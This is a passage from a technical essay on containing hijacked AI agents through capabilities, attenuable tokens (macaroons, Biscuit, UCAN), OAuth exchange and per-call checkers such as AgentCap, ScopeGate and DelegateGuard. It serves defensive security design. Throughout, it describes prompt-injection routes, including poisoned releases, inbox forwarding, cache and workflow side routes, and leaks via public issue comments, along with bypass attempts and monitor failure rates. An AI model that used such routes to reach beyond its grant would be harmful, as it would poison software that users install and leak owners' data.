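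Provenance has been more useful to investigators. In the Ultralytics attack, PyPI could see from the attestations that the first malicious versions had come through the project's workflow, so investigators could concentrate on the repository and the build. The later versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which suggested that the attacker had used a stolen token.

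An installer could also protect users in advance by refusing a new version without an attestation if all the package's earlier versions had one. That would have blocked the later Ultralytics releases, and probably the malicious version of mistralai if its earlier releases had attestations. PyPI expects attacks with stolen tokens to become less effective once installation tools make this check. The check would not stop an attack through a hijacked release job, because the job produces a valid attestation for the attacker.

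### The release agent with a separate publishing job

Suppose the maintainer in the release-agent example already uses trusted publishing, and one job both builds and publishes the repository's 40 packages. An attacker who hijacks the agent gets malicious code into the build. Any code in the job can publish, so the bound is still 40h.

The maintainer now moves publishing into a separate job. This alone may not lower the bound. If the new job uploads every package file it receives, the attacker can have the build job produce 40 poisoned packages with new version numbers and hand them all over. The publishing job has to know which package is due for release today, from a source that the build job can't change. It then refuses the other 39, and the bound falls to

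D ≤ h × min(1, 30 × 60) = h

with T again one hour.

The table compares an attacker who controls only the build steps with one who can also edit the repository's code and workflows. It assumes the reviewers approve today's expected release.

| Arrangement | Packages poisoned from the build steps | Packages poisoned by editing the repository |
|---|---|---|
| One job builds and publishes | 40 | 40 |
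| Separate job publishes whatever it receives | 40 | 40 |
| Separate job publishes only today's package | 1 | 40 |
| The same, in an environment with reviewers | 1 | 1, or 40 if the reviewers miss a changed workflow |

The only package left in the last row is the one the maintainer wants to release. The reviewers expect it, the publishing job accepts it, and its provenance is valid, so someone would have to examine the package itself to protect it.

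These figures also hold only if the agent cannot reach the publishing job by another route. At Cline, a shared cache was such a route. The maintainer therefore has to ensure that the publishing job doesn't use any cache, folder or script that the agent can change.

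## Capabilities and the confused deputy

If a publishing job is allowed to release any of 40 packages and gets the name of the one to release from another source, the job is only as safe as that source. Programmers ran into this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler overwrote the billing records of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

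### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in that directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to change it, even though the user did not.

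Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse every file in SYSX either, since some users may have legitimate access to that directory. A list of sensitive files would need an update whenever somebody added another. Each new permission in the rules for opening files made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke some legitimate program. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, they needed fourteen ANDs and ORs.

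The compiler had permissions from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence for SYSX, and it had no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them. That solved the billing file problem, but some programs soon needed permissions from more than two sources, and resources other than files also needed protection.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because its permissions came from two sources. An access control list, which records who may use a resource, doesn't prevent this kind of mistake because it identifies the program making a request but not the person the program is acting for. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for permission that a program exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a door that opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. The release agent's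 account-wide token gives it ambient authority if a tool attaches the token to every request.

In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everybody's salaries, and the agent, which has access for its administrative work, looks them up. The company can prevent this by limiting the agent to the employee's own permissions. This fails against prompt injection, because the person who started the task usually does have the permission. For example, the owner of an inbox is allowed to forward every message in it. An attacker who hides an instruction to forward those messages has no such permission, but nothing in the agent's request identifies the attacker.

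### A reference that includes the permission

Hardy's solution was to give the compiler capabilities instead of names. In 1966, Dennis and Van Horn had proposed that each computation have a list of capabilities. Each entry points to one object, such as a block of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, such as read or write. A program uses an entry by giving its position in the list. The operating system maintains the list, so a program can't invent an entry. In *Robust Composition* (2006), Miller describes a capability as a reference that inseparably combines the choice of an object, the permission to use it and the means of doing so.

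In this design, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the file that should receive it. The user would have no capability for the billing file and so could not supply one. The compiler wouldn't have to check anything, because it would never handle a name that might refer to somebody else's file.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, show the same difference with two ordinary Unix commands that copy a file:

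- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two names to the copying program. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file that the user might name.
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` opens both files first and passes them to the program already open. The program needs no other files.

In practice `cat` also runs with all the user's permissions, but it doesn't need them for this job. An agent's publishing tool that accepts any package name resembles `cp` because it needs permission to publish every package the agent might name.

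### Permission and authority

Miller distinguishes a program's permissions, which cover what it may do directly, from its authority, which covers everything it can cause, including through other programs. Suppose a program isn't allowed to write to the password file but can send text to a second program, which writes whatever it receives into that file. The first program has the authority to change the file but not the permission. Similarly, the agent that sorted Cline's bug reports had no permission to publish Cline, but it could alter a cache that the release job used.

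A review of permissions alone therefore misses some of the damage an attacker can do. But nobody can usually work out a program's exact authority, because it depends on how every other program will behave. Miller's answer is to calculate a set that is certainly large enough. One method looks only at which program holds references to what, and assumes that all of them are hostile. This is easy but often far too pessimistic. The other also takes into account the code of a few programs that the owner has reason to trust. The results are related as follows:

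actual authority ⊆ estimate that trusts some code ⊆ estimate from references alone

If the billing file is missing from either estimate, the program can't affect it. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these sets for a small programming language.

### How to compute what a compromised program can reach

The calculation works because references spread in only a few ways. According to Miller, a program can hold a reference to an object for one of four reasons:

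- It held the reference from the start.
- It created the object.
- Another program that held the reference created this program and built the reference in.
- Another program that held references to both of them sent it the reference in a message.

Guessing an object's name doesn't give a program access to it. Miller summarises the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity", meaning that if no chain of references links two groups of programs, they cannot create one.

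Suppose a maintainer gives an agent a notes file and an uploader, which is a short program that publishes new versions of one package. The uploader needs the maintainer's npm account. A backup program runs on the same computer.

| Program or object | References it holds |
|---|---|
| Agent | Notes file, uploader |
| Uploader | npm account |
| npm account | 300 packages |
| Backup program | Backup disk |

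To find the worst case after a hijack, the maintainer starts with the agent and adds the notes file and the uploader. The uploader could pass the agent its reference to the npm account, so the maintainer adds the account and then its 300 packages. The search ends there because nothing in this set leads to the backup program or its disk.

The search has to follow references in both directions. A program the agent calls can return a reference, and a program that calls the agent can include one in its request. If the backup program held a reference to the agent, the worst case would include the backup disk.

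The maintainer can now read the uploader's code. Suppose it accepts a release file, always publishes it under the same package name, and never returns the reference to the account. The three ways of looking at the agent then give different answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What may the agent use directly? | The notes file and the uploader |
| What might it affect if the uploader were hostile? | The notes file, the uploader, the account and all 300 packages |
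| What can it affect if the uploader works as written? | The notes file, the uploader and one package |

A list of the agent's permissions understates the damage it could do, because the list omits a package that the agent can poison. Looking only at references overstates the damage, because it makes the agent seem as dangerous as one that holds the account's own token. A useful estimate depends on how the uploader behaves, but the uploader is a short program with one purpose, so the maintainer can check it much more easily than a language model.

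### Revocation through a forwarder

A plain capability lasts indefinitely, and nobody can take it back from the program that holds it. The owner can instead hand out a forwarder, a method that David Redell described in 1974. In Miller's version, the owner creates a forwarder and a switch that share an on/off setting, then gives the agent the forwarder and keeps the switch. While the setting is on, the forwarder passes each request to the real object and returns the answer. Once the owner turns it off, the forwarder returns only an error.

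The agent still holds its capability, but the capability no longer works. Any copies the agent has given to other programs also stop working at the same moment, as Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out. The owner doesn't need to know where the copies went. Redirecting every use through one object therefore avoids part of the problem at Grafana Labs, where one forgotten credential was enough.

A forwarder that the owner can switch off only partly solves the problem of revoking an agent's access. An agent may hold ten forwarders with ten switches, and the owner may forget one. The object behind a forwarder might also return a direct reference to itself, which would bypass the forwarder. Miller's remedy for both is a membrane, which wraps every reference that passes through it, in either direction, in a new forwarder, and controls all the forwarders with a single switch.

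### The objections from 1975 and the replies

Doubts about capabilities are nearly as old as the idea. In *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, a chapter of the paper that set out least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) identify three problems. An owner who shares a file by giving someone a copy of its capability can't later disable that copy, because the recipient may have stored it anywhere. The recipient can also pass on further copies without the owner's knowledge. To find out who can reach the file, the owner would have to search the whole system for copies of the capability.

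Later authors went further and claimed that capability systems cannot revoke access at all and cannot stop a program from passing its access or data to outsiders (confinement). Miller, Yee and Shapiro call both claims myths. They answer the claim about revocation with Redell's forwarder.

The argument that capabilities cannot enforce confinement goes back to a 1984 paper by Boebert, which describes two programs, one with access to secrets and one without. The rules let the first program read public memory but not write to it. The second holds a capability to write to public memory and stores a copy of that capability there. The first program reads the copy and uses it to write secrets where anyone can see them.

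Miller, Yee and Shapiro reply that this works only if a program can copy a capability wherever it can copy data. Most capability systems keep the two apart, so permission to read data from a block of memory doesn't include permission to read capabilities from it. Without that second permission, the secret program can't obtain the capability. A program also needs a reference to a recipient to pass anything on, so the owner can confine a program by giving it no path to the outside.

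This reply doesn't protect a capability that is just a string of characters, and the paper accepts that Boebert's result holds for any system that can't tell capabilities from data. That matters for agents because a bearer token is such a string. So is a macaroon, a token that its holder can restrict before passing it on. A credential broker restores the separation between capabilities and data by keeping the string out of the agent's reach.

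Critics found the 2003 paper one-sided. Gutmann (2015) objected on a cryptography mailing list that anyone can refute "myths" with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that may not work in practice. In the same discussion, Jerry Leichter (quoted in Frantz 2015) complained that the paper answers objections by adding extensions to the capability model. His complaint is fair in that a forwarder is an extra program that somebody has to write and use consistently. But Redell had described forwarders almost thirty years before the paper, and several working systems supported them.

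The objection that capabilities make it hard to find out who has access has held up better. Saltzer and Schroeder knew of Redell's proposal and thought it helped only slightly with this problem. Miller concedes that a forwarder can make the problem worse, because a list of the programs permitted to use an object leaves out everyone who reaches it through a forwarder. Access control lists have the same gap whenever a listed program passes on requests for others, but they do show who has direct access. An owner who uses capabilities should therefore keep a separate record of what each agent received.

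### KeyKOS and EROS

Hardy and colleagues built an operating system, KeyKOS, in which programs reach everything through capabilities. Their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms for naming and protection. They had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage. Hardy also calls the performance excellent, but gives no measurements and worked for the company that made KeyKOS.

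The independent evidence in the 2003 paper is more modest. In a 1988 thesis, Paul Karger confirmed that KeyKOS could confine programs, and noted that it sometimes needed two calls and returns where another capability system needed one. Long chains of forwarders can also slow a program down, so KeyKOS and a later system, EROS, store where each chain leads.

Researchers proved in 2000 that the EROS confinement mechanism works. The proof covers the design, and Shapiro (2004), who led the work on EROS, said in lecture slides that nobody had verified the implementation and nobody would. A programming error could therefore still have let a confined program escape.

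Compatibility is probably a bigger problem than speed. Hardy believed that a system had to be built on capabilities from the start, because some systems that added them to older mechanisms had the disadvantages of both. An agent's owner can't rebuild npm or GitHub on capabilities. The practical option is to put a layer between the agent and these services, but any route around that layer restores ambient authority.

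### Checks on each tool call

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic audited three agent toolkits and found that none of them checks the values in a tool call. LangChain lets a developer's code observe a call before it runs, but the code's return value doesn't block the call. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, but not the values passed to it. Stripe's toolkit limits the types of action and the scope of the key, but forwards the amount, customer and redirect address that the model supplied. The paper uses "capability" to mean access to a tool, which differs from Miller's sense. In Miller's sense, a refund tool that accepts any account number is a very broad capability.

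Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that checks each call in five stages before the tool runs:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Every restricted value, such as a destination account, must be on the list of allowed values.
3. An amount of money must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, a call with outside effects must come with a trusted key that identifies the operation, which limits repeated execution.
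5. ScopeGate refuses anything that fails a check or causes an error.

The owner writes the policy, and the model must not be able to change it. An injected instruction can replace the account number in a call, but not the list of approved accounts that ScopeGate checks it against. If the model helped write that list, an attacker could use the model to add an account.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared ways to bypass ScopeGate's checks, including lookalike letters, invisible characters and values of the wrong type. None got past the final version. An earlier version had accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount because it only tested whether the amount exceeded the ceiling. An AI attacker then had 40 rounds to get past the checks and was told the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, nine malformed attempts, and two harmless calls, which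 ScopeGate allowed. In mock payment tests, three models each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate stopped all 30. In a separate check, it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These are small tests by the program's designer, and ten legitimate calls give little evidence of how often ScopeGate would obstruct real work. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so a hijacked agent could make many refunds just below it, to any account on the list, as long as each call had a valid key.

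*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes further and issues a signed capability for each call. In its banking example, the agent has to check the balance before it can send money, and the capability is valid for one payment within 30 seconds. AgentCap also records where important values came from. It refuses a payment if the recipient's account number appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read, but allows it if the user gave the same number. This directly addresses the mistake of Hardy's compiler, because the attacker can no longer name the target on which the agent uses its permission.

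The AgentCap paper reports tests on two sets of prompt-injection attacks, with 949 attacked tasks in one and 1,054 in the other. AgentCap reduced the attack success rate for both models tested, and to zero for GPT-5.4 on both sets. Each test was run once, and the attacks were the same with and without AgentCap, so none were designed to get around it. The paper warns that AgentCap can't make up for a policy that permits too much or trusts the wrong source. The limits of one payment and 30 seconds apply to each capability separately, and a hijacked agent can request another.

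### Why a hijacked agent is a harder case

If Hardy's compiler had held separate capabilities for the statistics and the debugging output, it would have used each for its intended purpose, because its programmers had written it to do so. A fully hijacked agent, however, uses every capability for whatever purpose the attacker chooses. Separate capabilities for 300 packages make it clear which package a request concerns, but the attacker can still use all 300.

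Capabilities can prevent misuse altogether when the attacker controls only a piece of data, such as a file name or an account number. If the attacker controls the agent, capabilities limit the damage only if the owner has given the agent few of them. Choosing those few for a particular task is a separate problem.

Even a single capability can allow a leak. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for agents that pass parts of a task to other agents. Each capability specifies who may use it, for what purpose, with which kinds of data and operations, and where the data may go. Two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 tasks containing an injection, and the monitor blocked all of these actions. In 90 longer runs, however, it reduced the leakage rate only from 84% to 20%.

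The paper also proves that a monitor that ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. In GitLost, that destination was a comment on a public GitHub issue. The paper therefore recommends combining capabilities with checks on content.

### The release agent with a reference to one package

The maintainer in the release-agent example can put the account's token in an uploader that always publishes today's package. Like a credential broker that allows only that package, the uploader lowers the bound to

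D ≤ h × min(1, 30 × 150) = h

The attacker needs two seconds to reach it. But the number of packages at risk depends on everything the agent holds, as the table shows. The table assumes that the repository's release workflow can publish all 40 of its packages without review.

| What the agent holds | Packages an attacker can poison |
|---|---|
| The npm account | 300 |
| 300 uploaders, one for each package | 300 |
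| One uploader | 1 |
| One uploader, and the right to edit the release workflow | 40 |
| One uploader that reveals the account's token in an error message | 300 |
| One uploader behind a forwarder, switched off before the hijack | 0 |

The fourth row shows the most likely mistake with a coding agent, because the agent's ordinary work includes editing the repository. The uploader is as narrow as it can be, but the agent has a second route to the registry through the repository. To close it, the maintainer would have to give the agent a reference that lets it edit the source code but not the workflow files, and use a separate publishing job that accepts only today's package.

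## Tokens the holder can narrow but not widen

An uploader can limit the release agent, but the maintainer has to write it, keep it running and send every release through it. A token that its holder can narrow doesn't need a separate program. The maintainer adds the restriction "only this package" to a copy of the account-wide token and gives that copy to the agent. The agent can add more restrictions but can't remove this one. Security engineers call this attenuation.

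*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares attenuation with two older ways of giving someone limited access. A go-between can forward the requests itself, as a credential broker does, or ask the service to issue a new, weaker credential. Both add delay and another party to trust, whereas the holder of a macaroon can derive a weaker one without contacting anybody.

### How a macaroon works

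Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, written HMAC(k, m), which turns a key k and a message m into a short string that looks random. Only someone who has k can compute this string, and nobody can work back from the string to k.

The service that issues a macaroon chooses a secret root key K and an identifier, and computes a signature:

σ₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

The macaroon consists of the identifier and σ₀. To restrict it, the holder writes a caveat, which is a condition that every request must meet, and hashes the caveat with the current signature as the key:

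σᵢ = HMAC(σᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The new macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats so far and only the latest signature. The holder never needs K. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, an article from the cloud company Fly.io, shows the whole step in a six-line Python function.

When a request arrives, the server finds K from the identifier and recomputes the chain of hashes from the caveats in the token. It refuses the request if the last hash differs from the token's signature or if any caveat is false for this request.

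Suppose that npm issued macaroons and that the maintainer held one for the whole account, with the identifier `acct-81`. At 14:00 on release day, the maintainer adds three caveats:

σ₀ = HMAC(K, "acct-81")
σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, "package = chart-tools")
σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, "version = 2.4.1")
σ₃ = HMAC(σ₂, "time < 14:10")

The agent receives the identifier, the three caveats and σ₃. The table shows what an attacker who hijacks it could try.

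| Attempt | What the server finds |
|---|---|
| Publish version 2.4.1 of chart-tools at 14:05 | The hashes match and all three caveats are true, so it accepts |
| Publish a different package | The hashes match, but the first caveat is false |
| Delete the time caveat | The chain now ends in σ₂, which doesn't match σ₃ |
| Change 14:10 to 23:59 | The last hash doesn't match σ₃ |
| Add a fourth caveat, "time < 23:59" | The hashes match, but the token still expires at 14:10 |

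To delete the time caveat successfully, the attacker would have to send σ₂ as the signature. The maintainer had σ₂ but did not pass it on, and nobody can compute it from σ₃. López-Alt's *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013) formally studies such schemes and, according to Birgisson and colleagues, proves three constructions secure.

A macaroon is still a bearer token, so this one works for anybody who copies it before 14:10.

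### Caveats that need proof from another service

The server can check a package name or a time by itself. A third-party caveat instead requires proof from another service, for example that a particular user has logged in or that a fraud check has passed. Suppose the maintainer wants the token to work only while a monitoring service considers the agent's session normal:

1. The maintainer chooses a random key and encrypts it, together with the condition, so that only the monitoring service can read them.
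2. The maintainer also encrypts the random key with the macaroon's current signature. Both encrypted messages go into the macaroon as a caveat, and the maintainer hashes them into the chain as usual.
3. Before publishing, the agent sends the first message to the monitoring service. If the condition holds, the service uses the random key to issue a small second macaroon, called a discharge. The discharge can have caveats of its own, such as an expiry time one minute away.
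4. The agent's software ties the discharge to the main macaroon, for example by hashing the two signatures together, and sends both to npm.
5. As npm recomputes the chain, it recovers the signature that decrypts the random key, and uses that key to check the discharge.

npm and the monitoring service never need to contact each other. The fourth step protects against a server that the agent contacts by mistake, which could otherwise reuse the discharge for its own requests. López-Alt's proofs also showed that the encryption in this scheme has to detect tampering as well as hide the contents.

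A hijacked agent can request a discharge just as an uncompromised one can, so the protection this caveat gives depends on how well the monitoring service judges which requests to grant. The caveat is more dependable as a way to revoke the token. Once the owner tells the service to stop issuing discharges, the token stops working within a minute, without anyone having to notify npm.

### PyPI's tokens are macaroons

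PyPI's API tokens already work this way. GitGuardian decoded 3,714 leaked PyPI tokens and read the restrictions in each without a secret key. A thief can do the same to find the tokens with the broadest permissions.

PyPI's website issues tokens for either a whole account or one project. But users can narrow a token further on their own computers, according to the documentation of pypitoken, a Python library for handling them. PyPI accepts an added expiry date or a list of several projects, although its website offers neither. A maintainer can therefore make a token that works for only one package and expires in ten minutes, though apparently not one limited to a single version. Few people are likely to do so. The library's developer wrote in *Pypitoken*, a post on Python's discussion forum, that nobody had really told users it was possible.

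### Biscuit and UCAN

The root key that verifies a macaroon can also create any other macaroon under that key, so the issuer can't share it and only the issuer can verify the token. Public-key signatures remove this limit. Birgisson and colleagues sketched a public-key version but preferred HMAC for its speed. On their test server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, an RSA signature took 458, and generating an RSA key pair took 54,000. The difference matters little for an agent whose language model takes seconds to choose each action.

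Biscuit is a token made of signed blocks. The issuer signs the first block together with a fresh public key, pk₁, and puts the matching private key, sk₁, into the token. Leaving out a label for the type of key, Biscuit's specification gives

sig₀ = sign(sk₀, data₀ + pk₁)

To restrict the token, the holder generates another pair of keys, signs the new block with sk₁, and replaces sk₁ in the token with sk₂:

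sig₁ = sign(sk₁, data₁ + pk₂)

Anyone who knows the issuer's public key, pk₀, can check the whole chain. An agent that receives the new token can't remove the last block, because a token that ended one block earlier would have to contain sk₁.

Biscuit's restrictions are rules in a form of Datalog, a logic language. An example in the Eclipse Foundation's *Biscuit authentication and authorization token* permits only requests to read a particular file. Because the language is so flexible, a holder could add a validly signed block that claims a new right, so signatures alone don't prevent widening. In the specification's example of this, the first block grants the right to read file1, and the holder adds a block claiming the right to read file2. The verifier's own rules ignore rights claimed in later blocks, so the addition has no effect.

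Zelenka, Holmgren and colleagues designed UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network), in which each step is a separate certificate called a delegation. Each delegation names an issuer, a recipient, a command, a policy and an expiry time. The last recipient signs the request and sends the chain of delegations with it. The server checks that the recipient of each delegation issued the next one and that none has expired. UCAN has holder binding because a copied chain is useless without the last recipient's private key.

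A UCAN policy can restrict the values in a request, but the owner has to word it carefully. One example in UCAN's delegation specification lets a program send email from Alice's address if *any* recipient is at example.com, so the specification correctly treats a message to one such recipient and one outsider as valid. An attacker who hijacked an agent with this permission could add their own address to every message. Replacing "any" with "all" would prevent that.

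UCAN also has a shortcut, called a "powerline", that passes on everything its issuer receives in future. It suits a person with several devices. If an owner gave one to an agent, N would grow whenever the owner gained access to something new.

| | Macaroon | Biscuit | UCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can verify it | Only the issuing service | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Anyone with the chain of delegations |
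| What a restriction can contain | Any condition the service understands, or proof from another service | Rules in a logic language | Conditions on the command and its values |
| Who can use a stolen copy | Anyone | Anyone | Only someone with the recipient's private key |
| How revocation works | The service deletes the root key or keeps a list | Verifiers keep a list of block signatures | An issuer in the chain sends a signed cancellation |

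Deleting a macaroon's root key cancels every token derived from it, including those the owner has forgotten. Cancelling only the agent's token is harder, because the service has no record of the tokens that holders derived themselves. This is the 1975 objection that an owner can't find out who holds a capability. Biscuit makes selective revocation easier because a derived token keeps all the earlier blocks. A verifier can list one block's signature as revoked and reject every token that includes the block, while the parent token, which lacks it, still works.

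In UCAN, anyone who issued a delegation in the chain can revoke that delegation or a later one. UCAN's revocation specification warns that this may not end the recipient's access, just as someone with two tickets to a film can still get in after the cinema cancels one. If an agent has received the same right through two chains, the owner has to revoke a delegation in each. The specification therefore recommends relying on narrow scope and early expiry, with revocation as a last resort.

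### The OAuth route

Most services that agents use accept OAuth tokens but none of these alternatives. Under OAuth, a program gets a weaker token by requesting one from the issuer. RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, lets the program submit its current token and specify the service and scope it needs. The program can also include a second token that identifies the agent acting for the user. The new token can then name both the user and the agent, which lets the service log both.

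Ordinary OAuth scopes are short labels such as "payments". RFC 9396 lets a program request more specific permission, such as a payment of a certain sum to a certain account. The issuer can show these details to the user and include them in the token, and the service can compare them with the request it receives. This addresses the problem Mellafe Zuvic found in agent toolkits, where permission to use a payment tool covered any amount and any recipient.

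The issuer takes part in every exchange, so it can record each token and refuse suspicious requests. But RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to be weaker than the old one and leaves that to the issuer's policy. A misconfigured issuer could therefore give a hijacked agent more access than it had, whereas the mathematics of a macaroon prevents the holder from widening its access.

The standard also doesn't tie the new token's lifetime to the old one's. Ory, an identity-software company, lets customers derive tokens from an API key. According to its *Token derivation security*, revoking the key prevents new derivations, but existing tokens work until they expire. Ory chose this so that one revocation wouldn't end thousands of sessions.

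A macaroon can carry OAuth's usual fields as caveats, and a service that looks up the token then receives the earliest expiry time it contains (Madden, 2024). Madden also gives reasons to avoid macaroons, mainly that they have no standard and that few people like the library most developers use.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to reach their tools, uses OAuth for authorization. Its November 2025 rules say a tool server must check that a token was meant for that server, so a token leaked from one tool shouldn't work at another. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that the rules don't standardise limits on individual calls, such as where a value may come from or which permissions an agent may not hold at the same time.

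### AgentCap's tokens and results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built AgentCap to add such limits to MCP. Each of its signed capabilities contains 13 fields. The main ones are the agent, the session, the action, the resource, the declared purpose, the expiry time and the budget (the number of calls allowed). Others list the steps that must come first and the permissions that the agent may not combine with this one. The signature protects these fields, but it can't show how much of the budget is left or whether someone has revoked the token, so a gateway in front of the tools tracks both.

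An agent can delegate a capability to another agent in the same session. If the parent's token has action *a*, resource *r*, budget *b*, expiry time *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the child's token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The budget and expiry time may stay the same, but the depth, which limits how many times agents can pass the capability on, has to fall. The rule prevents widening, but also one useful kind of narrowing. Because the resource has to stay the same, an agent with a capability to publish 40 packages can't give a helper the right to publish just one of them. The agent would need a separate capability for that package from AgentCap's policy engine.

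The budget rule also applies to each child separately, so by itself it would let a parent with a budget of ten create five children with budgets of ten each. The total stays at ten only if the gateway counts every child's calls against the parent's budget.

The table gives AgentCap's results on the two sets of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. It shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent still completed the user's task while under attack.

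| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 65.4% |

AgentCap reduced task completion slightly on AgentDojo and considerably on InjecAgent. Without an attack, the reduction was between 3.1 and 11.7 percentage points. AgentCap did better than Progent, which has the model write its own policy for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent completed 59.6% of tasks under attack, because its policies often refused legitimate values that the model had not foreseen.

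Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because they were meant to produce a misleading answer, not a tool call. Others used values that the policy did not restrict, or values from a source that the policy should have marked as untrusted but didn't.

These figures measure all of AgentCap's checks together. Attenuation itself was tested with only nine attempts to widen a delegated capability or reuse it in an unrelated session, and AgentCap refused them all. In another small test, short lifetimes and budgets achieved little alone. A system with only those two limits let through eight calls before its budget ran out, while AgentCap completed the task and blocked all three malicious calls.

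AgentCap also revokes capabilities automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused or abnormal call multiplies the score by 0.7. By default, an agent loses its write permissions after two such calls in a row and all its permissions after three. This makes R very short for a clumsy attacker, but an attacker who makes only permitted calls may never trigger revocation.

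### Where narrowing fails

Attenuation restricts whoever receives the weaker token, not whoever made it. If an agent narrows its own token before each call, it still has the original, and a hijacker will use that. A build job that stores an account-wide token and narrows it just before uploading has the same problem. Malware in the job, such as the compromised scanner at LiteLLM, would take the broad token. The owner has to narrow the token somewhere the attacker can't reach.

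A signature alone can't limit how many times a token is used, because the token looks the same on its fifth use as on its first. The service has to count the uses, and all its servers have to share the count. If a token allows five uses and four servers each keep their own tally, an attacker can use it 20 times. The caveat "version = 2.4.1" avoids this problem because the npm registry already keeps a shared list of published versions and never accepts the same version of a package twice.

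Narrow tokens limit damage less when an agent holds many of them. A hijacked agent with 40 tokens for one package each can poison 40 packages. Tokens can also be more dangerous together than separately, as when one reads private files and another posts in public. AgentCap's policy language lets the owner forbid such pairs, and a separate program checks the policy for any the owner missed. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the program examined all 28 pairs and confirmed that no permitted pair combined access to sensitive data with a way to send data outside. AgentCap applies these rules only within one session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave it to future work to track data that an agent stores in long-term memory and uses in a later session.

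A caveat has no effect unless the server enforces it. In the macaroon procedure, a server that doesn't recognize a caveat must refuse the request, which is the safe choice. Under UCAN's looser rule, the server must ignore a failed condition that isn't relevant to the request, so it has to determine relevance correctly. Old tokens can also become more powerful when a service changes. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. The existing tokens don't forbid deletion, so the service has to refuse it unless a token explicitly allows it.

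### The release agent with a narrowed token

With the three caveats from the earlier example, the bound for the release agent is

D ≤ h × min(1, 30 × 10) = h

if the registry accepts macaroons and the maintainer keeps the original token away from the agent. The table shows what happens under other conditions. In each row, the attacker hijacks the agent as soon as it receives the token.

| What the agent holds | Packages an attacker can poison |
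|---|---|
| Account-wide token with a ten-minute caveat only | 300 |
| Account-wide token limited to five uses, which four servers count separately | 20 |
| 40 tokens, each for one package | 40 |
| Token with all three caveats | 1 |
| The same token and the original it came from | 300 |
| The same token, at a registry that enforces only the time caveat | 300 |

By itself, the ten-minute caveat helps only against a thief who returns later, like any other short expiry time.

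The maintainer could protect the last package with a fourth caveat that contains a hash of the release file. The agent could then publish only that file. The registry would have to support such a caveat, and the maintainer would have to take the hash from a clean build that the agent can't influence.

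## Limiting an agent's authority to one task

A narrow token, an uploader and a credential broker all depend on somebody deciding what the agent may do, and a mistake in that decision can undo the protection they provide. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this with DelegateGuard, their monitor for agents that pass work to other agents. They ran the same 45 attacks each time and changed only the grant, which is the set of permissions that a task starts with. With the narrowest workable grant, no attack succeeded. When they added one outside web address for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded. Some grants were too restrictive. One that lacked permission to send anything stopped every attack but also blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

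### Why the grant has to come first

An agent may read a bug report and then request permission to publish 300 packages. The owner can't tell from the request whether the task or an attacker is behind it. The safe order is therefore:

1. The user states the task.
2. A person or program derives a grant from that request, without reading anything an outsider could have written.
3. A checker outside the model begins to enforce the grant.
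4. The agent reads emails, web pages or bug reports and works on the task.
5. The checker refuses every call that the grant doesn't cover.

This order treats the user's request as trustworthy. It gives no protection if the user pastes in a stranger's prompt, as an employee did in Anthropic's internal exercise with Claude Code.

The owner can write the rules by hand, have a model draft them for each request, or have a model write a complete plan that the agent can't depart from. Handwritten rules can be very exact, but somebody has to write them for every type of task, because one set for all tasks would be too loose. For example, an agent needs permission to send email if the user says "email Alice an update", but the same permission is dangerous if the task is to summarise unread messages.

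### Progent: rules drafted by a model

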